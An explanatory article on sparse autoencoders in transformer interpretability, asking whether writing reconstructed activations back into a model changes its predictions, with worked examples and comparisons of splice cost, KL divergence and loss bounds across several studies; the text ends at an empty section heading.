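# Does writing reconstructed activations back into a transformer change the behaviour being observed?

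## Reading an activation and writing one back

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what a neural network does from the numbers inside it. For language models, one of their main tools is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that turns one of the model's internal vectors into a short list of active "features". Many features match something a person can name. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues found one for the Golden Gate Bridge and others for errors in computer code (*Scaling Monosemanticity*, 2024). The SAE can also rebuild an approximate copy of the vector from the list of features.

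Many experiments replace the original vector with this copy partway through the model's run. The rest of the run then uses values that differ slightly from the ones the model computed. The model may therefore behave differently with the SAE attached (the observed run) than it would have on the same input without it (the unobserved run). Whether it does depends on exactly what the researcher writes back.

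### What the model computes

A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, takes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. This computation is called a forward pass. To generate text, a program draws a token from these probabilities, appends it, and runs another forward pass on the longer text.

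During the pass the model holds one vector per token, usually some hundreds or thousands of numbers long, and each layer adds to these vectors. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running sum the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel between layers. The stream does no processing itself. A layer reads from it with a linear projection, computes something and adds the result back in, and whatever the layer has added stays there unless a later layer actively deletes it. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, put the whole pass into two lines, which in slightly simplified notation read:

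h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + attention_ℓ + feedforward_ℓ

p(next token) = softmax(W_U LN(h_L))

Here h_ℓ is the residual stream after layer ℓ, and L is the last layer. The attention part of a layer moves information from one token's stream to another's, and the feed-forward part works on each token separately. After layer L, LN rescales h_L, the matrix W_U turns the result into one score per vocabulary token, and softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to one.

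A change made halfway up the model therefore remains in the sum that all later layers read, and attention can carry it into the streams of later tokens. If the change alters which token the program draws, the next pass starts from a different text.

The activation, written x from here on, is the vector at one layer for one token. Researchers access it through a hook, a piece of code attached to a layer. In PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, the hook runs every time a layer has computed its output, according to the manual page for one version of this function, *torch.nn.modules.module.register_module_forward_hook*. A hook that only reads the activation can return nothing, and the output then passes to the next layer unchanged. To write an activation back, the hook only has to return a new value, which replaces the output.

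### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE consists of an encoder and a decoder. In the notation of *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), with z for the code:

z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The matrices W and the offsets b are what the SAE learns. The function σ is a simple nonlinearity, often ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones alone. If x has n numbers, z has m of them, and m is normally much larger than n. Each of the m coordinates is a feature, and column i of W_dec is the direction of feature i in activation space. The reconstruction x̂ is therefore a weighted sum of directions, with the entries of z as weights, plus a fixed offset. What it misses is the error term:

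e = x − x̂

Below, Enc(x) and Dec(z) stand for the two formulas above.

Making a perfect copy would be easy if the SAE could use as many features as it liked. Give it one feature along each axis and one along each axis's opposite, 2n in all, and x̂ equals x for every possible activation. Such an SAE would also be useless, since its code would just be the activation again, written with more zeros. What makes the code worth reading is that only a few features are active at once, and training has to push for this. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, give the usual training loss as

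‖x − x̂‖² + α Σ |z_i|

in which the first term punishes reconstruction error and the second (the L1 penalty) punishes active features. A larger α gives a shorter list and a worse copy, and a smaller α gives the reverse.

The copy stays inexact for a geometric reason. With k features active, x̂ can only lie in a flat, k-dimensional slice of the activation space. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trains SAEs with 16,384 features, about 32 of them active at a time, on GPT-2 small, whose activations have 768 numbers. Adjusting 32 weights cannot produce every point in 768 dimensions. The SAE may pick a different 32 features for each token, but the possible slices, though enormous in number, are finite and leave almost all of the space uncovered. The copy would be exact only if the model's activations fell precisely on those slices, and in practice they do not.

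The L1 penalty adds a second source of error. Suppose an activation extends a distance a along a single feature of unit length. The loss is then (a − z)² + αz, which is minimized at z = a − α/2, always a little less than a. Shu and colleagues call this shrinkage bias in their survey. Several newer designs are partly meant to avoid it, for instance by keeping only the k largest entries of z and dropping the penalty.

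The size of the reconstruction error varies widely. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features, on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 production model. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the activations' variance around their mean, leaving up to 35% in the error term. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) reports an error of 1–15% of the variance in SAEs for Pythia-70M, a very small open model. Better training may reduce the error, but it is unclear by how much, and the post *what is the functional role of sae errors* raises the possibility that part of it is irreducible.

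### A small example

Three dimensions are enough to show most of what can happen. Take the activation x = (3, 1, 0.5) and an SAE with two features, one along the first axis and one along the second, and no offset in the decoder. (A real SAE has more features than dimensions. This one has fewer so that the arithmetic fits on a line.) Suppose the encoder gives the code z = (2.9, 1). Then

x̂ = 2.9 · (1, 0, 0) + 1 · (0, 1, 0) = (2.9, 1, 0)

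e = x − x̂ = (0.1, 0, 0.5)

The squared length of e is 0.01 + 0.25 = 0.26, which is about 2.5% of the squared length of x, 10.25. This is a good reconstruction by the standards of the SAEs above, though the comparison is loose because variance explained is an average over many activations and the 2.5% is for a single vector.

The 0.1 part of the error comes from a feature that the SAE has but whose activation it underestimates. The L1 penalty tends to cause this. The 0.5 part lies along an axis for which the SAE has no feature, so no change to the code could restore it.

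### Three ways to run an SAE beside a model

Let F stand for everything the model does after the layer in question, so that the unobserved run ends in F(x). (F also takes the activations of the other tokens, which the notation leaves out.) A researcher who attaches an SAE at that layer can hand one of three vectors on to F:

| Mode | Later layers receive | In the example, with no feature edited |
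|---|---|---|
| Read-only | x | (3, 1, 0.5) |
| Replacement write-back | x̂ | (2.9, 1, 0) |
| Error-preserving edit | x + Dec(z′) − Dec(z) | (3, 1, 0.5) |

In read-only use, the hook copies x and returns nothing, and the encoder works on the copy. The sample code in the *Usage Guide* for SAELens, an open-source SAE library, works this way. Its hook stores the layer's output, and the program computes the features after the pass finishes. The model receives nothing from the SAE, so even a bad SAE cannot affect that pass.

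In replacement write-back, the hook returns x̂, and the run ends in F(x̂), which is the same as F(x − e). The notation for this, do(x ← x̂), follows Marks and colleagues, who write do(a = a_patch) when they set an internal value by hand and let the rest of the computation run. The "do" comes from causal inference, where it distinguishes forcing a quantity to take a value from observing that it has that value. The distinction applies here because the model computed (3, 1, 0.5) and the researcher overwrote it with (2.9, 1, 0).

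How much of the model loses access to e depends on where the SAE sits. If x is the residual stream itself, and the hook overwrites it at every token, later layers have no other source from which to recover e. If x is only the output of one attention or feed-forward part, everything that earlier layers added to the stream still passes by untouched. Marks and colleagues' results fit this picture. On a grammar task, taking away the error terms in the residual stream severely disrupted Pythia-70M, while taking away those of the attention and feed-forward outputs did less harm. (Their test also held many other parts of the model at average values, so it is not a clean measurement of write-back alone.)

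The error-preserving edit is for researchers who want to change a feature and see what happens. They encode x into z, change some entries to get z′, and add only the difference between the two decoded vectors:

x′ = x + Dec(z′) − Dec(z)

Since x − Dec(z) is e, this equals Dec(z′) + e, so the edit changes the features and leaves the error term as it was. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) use this form on models that control robots in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*. They multiply chosen features by a factor, and when the factor is 1, the two decoded vectors cancel and x′ = x. With its error term switched on, the SAELens library also recovers x, up to rounding, by computing e and adding it to the SAE's output.

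In the example, switching off the second feature gives z′ = (2.9, 0). The error-preserving edit then gives (3, 0, 0.5), which differs from x only by the change the researcher asked for. Writing back the edited code gives (2.9, 0, 0), which differs from x in all three coordinates.

When no feature is edited, write-back is the only one of the three modes that changes the input to later layers. Researchers can also use it unintentionally. SAELens has a convenient function that runs a model with an SAE attached and stores the feature values, and someone who only wants to look at features might well use it. Unless they have switched on the error term, the model runs on the reconstruction, x̂. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that unedited reconstructions worsened next-token prediction in all nine models tested.

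### Did the instrument change the run, and is its reading right?

People often confuse the question of whether attaching an SAE changed the model's behaviour with the question of whether the SAE's features correctly describe that behaviour. Answering one does not answer the other.

In the small example, read-only use leaves the run unchanged, which is the best possible answer to the first question. The reading, z = (2.9, 1), omits the 0.5 on the third axis. If the model's next word depends on that 0.5, the researcher's explanation leaves out the cause, even though the recording of the run is faithful.

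Even when a feature is active and has a sensible label, its effect on the output may differ from what the label suggests, because labels usually come from looking at the texts on which a feature fires. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested this on Claude 3 Sonnet by pushing 29 features up and down and scoring the model's answers. A feature for anti-abortion views raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, although it did not appear to fire on texts about immigration. The feature explicitly about immigration moved the same score by only 3.9%. These numbers do not carry over directly to ordinary runs, since the sample is small for a dictionary of millions of features and strong pushes may put the model into states it would never reach by itself. They still show that a label is a hypothesis about what a feature does. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that they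 had no rigorous method for checking whether their features faithfully capture the model's computations.

Write-back is attractive for answering the second question, and I think this is why people confuse the two questions. Under do(x ← x̂) on the residual stream, later layers receive only the decoded features and a fixed offset, so the code fully accounts for what they receive in the run that ends in F(x̂). Whether it also explains the run that ends in F(x) depends on how much the model's computation depended on e, which is the first question.

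There is a similar gap when researchers judge a reconstruction by how much information survives in it. A common test is to train a small classifier, or readout, to recover some property of the text from x, train another to recover it from x̂, and compare the two. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* proves guarantees of this kind but states that they do not imply that the original model's later layers can use the reconstruction. A readout trained on x̂ can learn new weights that compensate for the loss of e, while the model's later layers keep their original weights.

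## Measuring how far the model's predictions move

Running the model's own later layers on the reconstruction and checking their predictions is a more direct test than a readout. Each position in the text then has two predicted distributions, p from the unobserved run and q from the run with x̂ written back. Comparing them in full would take one number per vocabulary token at every position, so researchers report averages. Each average omits some information, so a write-back that looks harmless by one measure can look drastic by another.

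### Variance explained

The number that most often accompanies an SAE does not involve p or q at all. Variance explained is

1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − x̄‖²

where x̄ is the mean activation and E is an average over tokens. An SAE that always outputs the mean scores 0, and a perfect copy scores 1. The formula treats all directions in activation space alike, although errors of equal size can do very unequal damage. It also adds up squared lengths, so a few enormous activations can outweigh everything else.

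In many transformers, a handful of activation coordinates take extremely large values at a few tokens, often including the first. Early feed-forward layers produce these "massive activations", and attention in other layers then goes largely to the tokens that have them, mostly regardless of the text's content. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* finds that in the middle layers of ten models, a single direction, the first principal component (PC1), accounts for 70–99.9% of the variance in activations.

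Let w be PC1's share of the variance. The error splits into a part along PC1 and a part at right angles to it, which gives

unexplained variance = w · (unexplained along PC1) + (1 − w) · (unexplained elsewhere)

The SAEs in the study reconstruct the PC1 part almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero. In Qwen-2.5-7B, w is 99.888%, so errors outside PC1 get a weight of only about 0.1%. The SAE for that model explains 99.96% of the total variance but misses 33% of the variance outside PC1, where most of the information about the particular text must be.

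### Splice cost

Measuring the effect on predictions requires running the rest of the model. The usual measure is the cross-entropy loss, the average of −ln p(next token) over the actual next tokens in a text. Its unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. Raising e to the loss gives the perplexity, the number of equally likely options that would produce the same loss. If p is the model's original prediction and q is its prediction after the splice, the change in loss is the loss under q minus the loss under p.

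*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports this cost for nine models. Each SAE reconstructs the residual stream after a middle layer, has four times as many features as the activation has dimensions, and keeps 64 of them active per token. The text comes from Wikipedia. Losses and costs in the table are in nats. The last column is for a modified SAE, described in the next few paragraphs.

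| Model | Variance explained | Missed outside PC1 | Loss before | Splice cost | Cost with bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 99.6% | 14.1% | 3.958 | 0.081 | 0.074 |
| Pythia-70M | 98.0% | 11.3% | 4.540 | 0.176 | 0.175 |
| Pythia-160M | 99.0% | 14.9% | 3.953 | 0.159 | 0.147 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 99.1% | 22.7% | 3.190 | 0.108 | 0.097 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 98.7% | 28.4% | 2.967 | 0.238 | 0.213 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.2% | 25.5% | 2.725 | 0.089 | 0.086 |
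| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.96% | 33.0% | 2.510 | 0.115 | 0.065 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 95.3% | 20.8% | 3.107 | 0.089 | 0.084 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93.3% | 21.7% | 2.884 | 0.080 | 0.078 |

Splicing raises perplexity by between 8% and 27%. These figures come from one SAE per model and 256 short text sequences, so a gap like that between 0.080 and 0.089 in loss increase means little. The gap between Gemma-2-9B and Pythia-6.9B is more meaningful. Gemma's SAE explains the least variance in the table, yet splicing it in raises the loss least. Pythia-6.9B's SAE explains much more variance, but its loss increase is three times as large. Counting only the error outside PC1 ranks these two correctly, but it doesn't work in general, since Pythia-70M has the smallest error outside PC1 and the second-largest loss increase. Part of the problem is that these are different models, and some may tolerate error better than others.

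### How a few large activations distort the SAE

Massive activations affect the SAE itself as well as its score. Suppose an activation is a·v, where v is the unit vector along PC1 and a is very large. One feature pointing along v could reproduce it exactly. Two features on opposite sides of v, each at an angle θ to it, could do the same if each has weight a/(2 cos θ), because their components perpendicular to v cancel. This works for any θ below 90°. The SAEs in this study are TopK SAEs, which keep only the k largest entries and have no sparsity penalty, so training does not favour the single feature.

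In practice, the trained SAEs use many features to represent the PC1 component. On tokens with very large activations, about 63 of the 64 active features in the SAEs for GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B were at least slightly aligned with PC1, leaving almost none to represent the rest of the activation.

The study's remedy, the bypass, subtracts the mean and the PC1 component from x, has the SAE reconstruct the remainder, and adds both back to the reconstruction before the model continues. This makes the replacement only partial, because for every token later layers receive one number, the size of the PC1 component, directly from the model instead of from the list of features.

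The bypass reduced the shift in predictions caused by splicing by 43.8% in Qwen but only 2.8% in Gemma-2-9B. Gemma's SAE had less to gain because PC1 holds 69% of the variance there, but PC1's share can't fully explain the difference, since in Llama-3.1-8B it holds 96.7% and the shift fell by only 3.2%. A likelier explanation is that Qwen's original SAE lost features to PC1 on ordinary tokens too, about 27 of the 64, compared with 3 in GPT-2 and 1 in Pythia-1.4B. (The study gives no such count for Llama.) In all nine models, the bypass reduced both the error outside PC1 and the shift in predictions, though it brought none of the shifts near zero.

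### Loss recovered

Many papers turn the splice cost into a percentage:

loss recovered = 1 − (L_spliced − L) / (L_ablated − L)

L is the original loss, and L_ablated is the loss after the researcher replaces the activation with zero (zero ablation) or with the mean x̄ (mean ablation). A score of 100% means splicing in the reconstruction did not increase the loss, and 0% means the reconstruction was no better than the ablation.

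Take GPT-2 from the table, and assume for illustration that zero ablation gives a loss of 12 nats. Then

loss recovered = 1 − 0.0805 / (12 − 3.958) = 99.0%

Perplexity still rises by 8.4%, from 52.3 to 56.7, even though the percentage looks close to perfect. The percentage is high because the ablated model is such a poor baseline. Guessing uniformly among GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens gives a loss of 10.8 nats, so an ablated model with a loss of 12 nats would do worse than guessing, and almost any working reconstruction would score well against it.

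Mean ablation is normally the harder test because it gives later layers a more typical input. If mean ablation gave 7 nats (again an assumed value), the same splice would score 97.4%. An SAE that had learned only the mean would score 0% against mean ablation but could still score fairly well against zero ablation. Loss recovered therefore cannot be compared between papers unless they ablate the same way, and the raw increase in loss from the splice is easier to interpret.

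One can also express the increase in loss in terms of training compute. Loss falls fairly predictably as training runs get larger, so one can estimate how much compute would have produced a model as bad as the spliced one. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) puts this at about 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute for an SAE on GPT-4. The figure is now of historical interest, since it comes from one SAE on one 2023 model, but it shows how a loss difference that looks small can correspond to a large drop in capability.

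### Equal loss, different predictions

All the measures built on cross-entropy look only at the probability of the token that actually came next. Suppose there are three candidates, and the first is the one in the text:

p = (0.5, 0.4, 0.1)

q = (0.5, 0.1, 0.4)

The loss is ln 2 in both cases, so the splice adds no loss. But sampling from q will pick the second token a quarter as often as before and the third four times as often.

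The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence registers such a shift. It is

KL(p‖q) = Σ p_i ln(p_i / q_i)

with the sum running over the whole vocabulary. It is zero only if p and q are identical, and in the example it is 0.3 · ln 4, or about 0.42 nats. Since KL has no sign, it cannot tell an improvement from a deterioration. It also gives little weight to events that were rare to begin with. If the write-back raises a token's probability from 0.01% to 1% and shrinks everything else in proportion, the KL is less than 0.01 nats, although the token is now a hundred times as likely. For a researcher who studies a rare behaviour, that could be the only change that matters.

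Top-token agreement is the share of positions at which p and q have the same most likely token. It is easy to understand, and it is the right measure if the program always picks the top token. However, it ignores everything below the top token, so it shows no change in the example above. When two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny shift in probability can also change which one is on top.

In real models too, the loss can stay almost the same while the predictions change. In *ScopeSAE*, Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained several SAEs on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model. Writing back the output of one variant changed the loss by only −0.005, but its KL was 522.5. That is roughly five times the KL of an ordinary TopK SAE, which was 109, even though the TopK SAE raised the loss by 0.10. The KL figures are probably so large because they are sums over sequences of 512 tokens. If so, the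 variant moved the distribution by about 1 nat per token.

### A guarantee for the average

Measurements like these describe only the text that was tested. In *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) use the spliced model to derive a bound on the original model's loss that also covers new text from the same source. The bound becomes useless if the SAE loses too much information.

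An ordinary cross-entropy loss has no upper limit, which rules out simple guarantees. They therefore mix the model's distribution half and half with a uniform one before taking the loss. The smoothed loss always lies in an interval of fixed width Δ, about 17 bits for Llama-3-8B. (They work in bits.) The bound is then

R(M) ≤ R(proxy) + ε + Δ · η

R(M) is the original model's average smoothed loss over all texts from the source. The proxy is the spliced model restricted to the pool of features that appeared in a separate calibration sample. The loss gap ε is the average absolute difference in loss between the original and the unrestricted spliced model, and η is the probability that a new text needs a feature outside the pool.

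The proof has two steps. First, the original's loss on any text is at most the spliced model's loss plus the absolute difference between the two, and that difference averages ε over texts. Second, the restricted proxy behaves exactly like the spliced model unless the text needs a missing feature, which happens with probability η and can shift the loss by at most Δ. Researchers can only estimate these quantities from N texts, so the full theorem adds a safety margin proportional to 1/√N.

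For an SAE at layer 30 of Llama-3-8B's 32 layers, the three terms are 6.21, 0.92 and 17 · 0.0029 ≈ 0.05 bits, or 7.17 in total. With 10,000 texts and 95% confidence, the margin adds 0.75, so the bound is 7.92 bits. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal count a bound as informative ("non-vacuous") if it is below the loss of a uniform guess, here 16.97 bits. They get a much tighter bound of 5.50 bits by measuring the original model directly, as they point out, so the bound computed through the SAE is useful only as a test of the SAE.

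They repeated the test at eight layers and also measured KL divergence and top-token agreement. The second column leaves out the sampling margin, so it shows the best value the bound could reach with unlimited data.

| Layer | Sum of the three terms (bits) | KL (bits per token) | Top-token agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 26.29 | 12.05 | 0.8% |
| 8 | 25.24 | 11.14 | 0.0% |
| 12 | 19.32 | 7.70 | 14.7% |
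| 16 | 17.05 | 5.93 | 18.1% |
| 20 | 12.52 | 3.87 | 36.2% |
| 24 | 10.72 | 2.96 | 46.6% |
| 28 | 10.55 | 3.06 | 49.6% |
| 30 | 7.17 | 1.11 | 67.0% |

Up to layer 16 no amount of data would make the bound informative. (Between layers 24 and 28, KL gets slightly worse while agreement gets slightly better, so even these two measures need not move together.)

Write-back is not generally safer late in a model. In GPT-2, the bounds for six layers between 0 and 10 lie close together. Zeng and colleagues trained a separate SAE for each layer of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, where the effect of write-back tends to grow with depth, from 0.07 at layer 3 to 0.39 at layer 15, the last one.

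The early-layer figures for Llama-3-8B are also suspiciously bad. At layer 16, write-back raised the loss by 5.4 bits, or 3.8 nats. In the nine-model table, a different SAE at the same depth of the closely related Llama-3.1-8B raised it by only 0.089 nats, about a fortieth as much. The two studies used different text and measured loss differently, but that hardly accounts for a factor of forty. A more plausible cause is that Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal kept only 64 active features in an SAE built to use 192, to treat all their models alike. Their sequences were also only 32 tokens long. The Llama figures therefore probably reflect the mismatched SAE at least as much as the model itself.

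### Why the bound does not cover a particular behaviour

The inequality limits the original model's loss, which anyone can measure without it, but not the distance between p and q. At layer 20 the bound is informative given enough data, but the two runs agree on the top token only 36% of the time. A researcher who used that SAE to explain why the model predicted a certain token would usually be studying a run in which a different token ranks first.

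The loss gap ε is closer to the measure we want, but it is also an average. It averages the loss over each text's tokens before taking the absolute difference, so a rise at one token can cancel a fall at another. Rare events also have almost no effect on it. If a behaviour depends on one token in ten thousand, a write-back could reverse it every time and still add at most 0.0017 bits to the average, because the smoothed loss at that token can change by at most 17 bits. An addition that small would go unnoticed next to a loss gap of 0.92.

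The bound can also change with the amount of calibration text, even if the write-back stays the same. With a calibration sample of 0.28 million tokens, the layer-30 bound was 12.05 bits, because a quarter of the new texts needed a feature missing from the sample. With eight times as much calibration text, the bound fell to 7.92 bits, while the loss gap stayed practically the same. The guarantee holds only for text from the same source as the samples. When Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal recalculated the bounds on other text, they remained informative with 15% of the tokens replaced at random, but not when all the tokens were random. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal limit their notion of faithfulness to average predictive loss.

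### When write-back lowers the loss

In Zeng and colleagues' results, splicing at first appears to improve the model's predictions. When they write their reconstructions back into Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the loss falls by 0.20, and loss recovered (against zero ablation) reaches 103%. The loss also falls in three other models, by between 0.12 in Llama-3.1-8B and 1.15 in Qwen2.5-0.5B.

The main difference from an ordinary SAE is that ScopeSAE does not stay at one layer. For each token it picks one layer from a range in the middle of the model, using the score

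s_ℓ = ∇ ln p(next token) · h_ℓ

where h_ℓ is the residual stream after layer ℓ and the gradient ∇ gives the direction in which h_ℓ would have to move to raise the probability of the next token fastest. The score estimates how much ln p would fall if one set h_ℓ to zero. ScopeSAE picks the layer with the highest score, trains a single SAE on the activations selected in this way, and later writes each reconstruction back at the layer it came from.

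In the main experiments, "next token" in this formula means the token that actually comes next in the text. The method therefore uses the correct answer to choose where to intervene, but there is no correct answer when a model is generating new text. To check whether using the correct answer explains the result, Zeng and colleagues retrained the SAE with the model's own most likely token instead, and the loss still fell, by 0.206.

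The control rules out the simplest form of leakage but perhaps not all of it. According to the paper, the gradients come from a single backward pass. When such a pass is run on a whole text, it normally combines a token's influence on its own prediction with its influence on all later predictions, which depend on the words that actually follow. If the code works this way, future text could still affect the choice of layer. In either version, the model has to complete one forward and one backward pass before the write-back can start, so the procedure is more like a second run through the text than an observation of the first.

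The size of the gains is another reason for caution. A fall of 1.15 nats would cut Qwen2.5-0.5B's perplexity by more than two thirds, a large gain from compressing one activation per token. Zeng and colleagues suggest that smaller models have more room to improve. Their numbers also imply that the unmodified Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct has a loss of nearly 4 nats, about the same as the table above shows for GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019. The comparison is rough because texts and tokenizers differ, but the original model may have been performing worse than it normally would. Independent replication would help.

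Even if the gains are entirely real, the write-back is not a neutral observation. The loss fell by 0.44 on tokens where the original model's top prediction was correct, and rose by 0.14 where it was wrong. So on average the write-back strengthened correct predictions and made mistakes worse. For someone studying those mistakes, this is interference, just as an overall increase in loss would be. The KL divergence for ScopeSAE was 495, compared with 109 for the TopK SAE that made the loss worse.

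Zeng and colleagues then retrained the decoder with an extra penalty on the KL divergence from the original model, leaving the encoder unchanged. KL dropped from 495 to 98. The loss went from 0.20 below the original model's to 0.07 above it.

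## Why errors of equal size have unequal effects

In the nine-model table, the SAE that explained the least variance also raised the loss least. This can happen because the length of e measures only how far write-back moves an activation, while the effect on the predictions also depends on the direction. Later layers respond strongly to changes in some directions and hardly at all to changes in others.

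### Direction and sensitivity

Let F(x) now be the list of scores, called logits, that go into the final softmax. For a small error the response is close to linear:

F(x − e) ≈ F(x) − J e

The matrix J (the Jacobian) has one row per vocabulary token and one column per coordinate of x. Each entry is the rate at which one token's score changes as one coordinate changes. Which of two tokens ranks higher depends only on the gap between their scores. If w is the difference between their rows of J, write-back changes this gap by about −w · e.

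In the small example, suppose the candidates are "is" and "are", w = (0.2, 0, −4), and the gap is exactly w · x, with a positive gap favouring "is". Then

gap in the original run = 0.2 · 3 + 0 · 1 − 4 · 0.5 = −1.4

gap after write-back = 0.2 · 2.9 + 0 · 1 − 4 · 0 = 0.58

Writing the reconstruction back makes "is" more likely than "are", where before "are" was more likely. If these are the only two candidates, the probability of "is" rises from 20% to 64%, although the error has only 2.5% of the activation's squared length. Almost all of the change comes from the component of 0.5 along the third axis, for which the SAE has no feature. An error of the same length (0.51) along the second axis would have left the gap at −1.4.

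In n dimensions, a random error typically has about 1/√n of its length along any given direction. GPT-2 small has n = 768, so an error along w changes the gap about 28 times as much as a typical random error of the same length. The effect on KL is even more uneven, because for small errors KL is about half the variance of the score changes, with each token weighted by its probability under p, and so grows with the square of the error. J also differs between layers, and an early error passes through more layers that can amplify it. This may have contributed to Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal's poor early-layer figures.

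The usual SAE training loss contains nothing about J. As the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out, squared error weights a direction by how much the activations vary along it, which can differ from its effect on the output. The survey describes an experiment by Braun and colleagues in which an ordinary SAE devoted 593 features to a cluster around one high-variance direction. Replacing the activations' values along that direction with values from other inputs, at every token after the first, barely changed the output. (An SAE trained on the model's output devoted two features to it.)

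Two studies from 2026 show that the size of an error can be a poor guide to its effect. In the comparison by Zeng and colleagues, RouteSAE, an earlier design that also works across several layers, has a larger normalized error than the ordinary TopK SAE (0.17 against 0.13) but a smaller KL (83 against 109). Their own ScopeSAE has the largest error of the three (0.24) and by far the largest KL, but it lowers the loss. They explain that it discards parts of the activation that do not help the prediction, and that making the correct token more likely necessarily moves the output away from the original model's. This second effect seems too small to account for the KL. Raising a token's probability from 50% to 61% lowers the loss on it by 0.2 nats, about ScopeSAE's average gain, but produces a KL of only 0.025 nats. ScopeSAE's KL is probably about 1 nat per token, so most of it must come from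 something else.

*Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) compares six SAEs at one location in Gemma-3 1B, on tasks such as copying and subject–verb agreement. The study predicts the joint effect of several features from their separate effects and counts how often the prediction has the wrong sign. These sign errors had correlations of only −0.11 to −0.01 with unexplained variance, so SAEs with better reconstructions gave no better predictions. A direct measure of how far the separate effects fail to add up correlated more strongly with the sign errors, but still only at 0.27 to 0.43. The experiment tests combinations of features and does not measure splice cost.

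### SAE error against random error

By the argument above, most SAE errors would have fairly mild effects if they pointed in random directions. Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*, compared them with random errors in GPT-2 small, using 2 million tokens of text. He replaced the residual stream at one layer with x̂ at every token and measured the KL divergence from the original predictions. He then repeated the run, replacing each x̂ with a random point at the same distance from x, which kept the size of each error but randomised its direction. KL was 2.2 to 4.5 times as high with the reconstructions as with the random points, depending on the layer, and the rise in loss was 2 to 4 times as large.

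The harm comes from the direction of x̂ rather than from shrinkage, which makes x̂ shorter than x. When Gurnee kept the direction of x and only cut its length to that of x̂, KL stayed close to zero. Stretching x̂ back to the length of x made the result slightly worse.

Another possibility is that SAE errors at neighbouring tokens resemble each other and add up, while random errors tend to cancel. To check, Gurnee replaced the activation of only the 32nd token in 16,000 texts, using either the reconstruction or a random point, and followed the predictions over the next 16 tokens. Both replacements did less harm than before. The reconstruction still produced more than twice the KL of the random point at the replaced token, and also at the following token for every layer except the last.

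The gap was much smaller for SAEs on attention outputs. Their KL was 0.9 to 1.7 times that of the random points, and the change in length explained more of it. Gurnee had expected a weaker effect because replacing an attention output leaves the rest of the residual stream intact.

These are averages, and individual tokens varied a lot. Gurnee compared individual reconstructions with 500 random points each. Many reconstructions did about as much harm as a typical random point, and many did far more. A commenter on Gurnee's post tentatively suggested that the SAE may have learned the right feature directions but get the amounts slightly wrong. Its errors would then lie along the directions that later layers read. In the small example, the 0.1 on the first axis is an error of this type.

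### A fairer random error

Gurnee also raised the possibility that the random points were a poor baseline. If activations had 1,000 coordinates but varied in only 500 dimensions, and later layers were mostly insensitive to the other 500, about half of a random error's squared length would fall in dimensions with little effect. An error of the same size confined to the 500 dimensions in use would have twice as much squared length there. Since KL grows with the square of the error, it would cause about twice the KL. An SAE could do that much worse than random without any special defect. By the same arithmetic, factors of 2.2 to 4.5 would require later layers to be insensitive to between 55% and 78% of the dimensions. Real activation spaces have no such sharp boundary, but activations do vary far more in some directions than in others.

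Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, therefore built random errors that share this unevenness. They drew two vectors, x₁ and x₂, from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of real activations, and moved x by the length of the SAE error along

d = x₁ − x₂

The direction d should not contain x. Moving along a direction such as x₁ − x, which includes −x, partly erases the activation and does considerably more damage. Heimersheim and Mendel used directions of this kind in an earlier experiment, a baseline that Lee and Heimersheim consider flawed. They also tried using real activations from other positions in the data as x₁ and x₂.

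Lee and Heimersheim first reproduced Gurnee's result with evenly spread random points. Most of the gap closed when they used either kind of matched direction. At layer 6, KL was nearly the same for the SAE as for the matched random errors, across SAEs with different numbers of active features. The agreement varied considerably at other layers, and they don't explain why. Drawing x₁ and x₂ from real activations instead of the normal distribution made little difference, so the covariance seems to account for most of what Gurnee's baseline was missing. Direction still mattered within layer 6. When they scaled the errors of several ordinary SAEs to the same length, the errors of the sparser SAEs changed the output more.

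This largely answers the claim that SAE errors are pathological. On average, they are about as harmful as other errors of the same length that follow the shape of the activation space. But those other errors are far from harmless. The difference between two real activations is a mixture of whatever the two texts contain, so an SAE error that matches it disturbs the predictions about as much as blending in some unrelated content. The reply changes only the baseline for comparison. It does not reduce the KL that Gurnee found after write-back, so someone who needs the observed run to equal the unobserved run still has the same difference to deal with.

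Both experiments used GPT-2 small and relied mainly on averages. Massive activations might make the comparison harder to repeat on larger models. In Qwen-2.5-7B, a random error with matching covariance would point almost entirely along PC1, while the SAE error in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* lies almost entirely outside it. The covariance-matched baseline would be as unlike the SAE error as Gurnee's baseline was. A fair test would probably have to treat PC1 separately.

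### Activation plateaus

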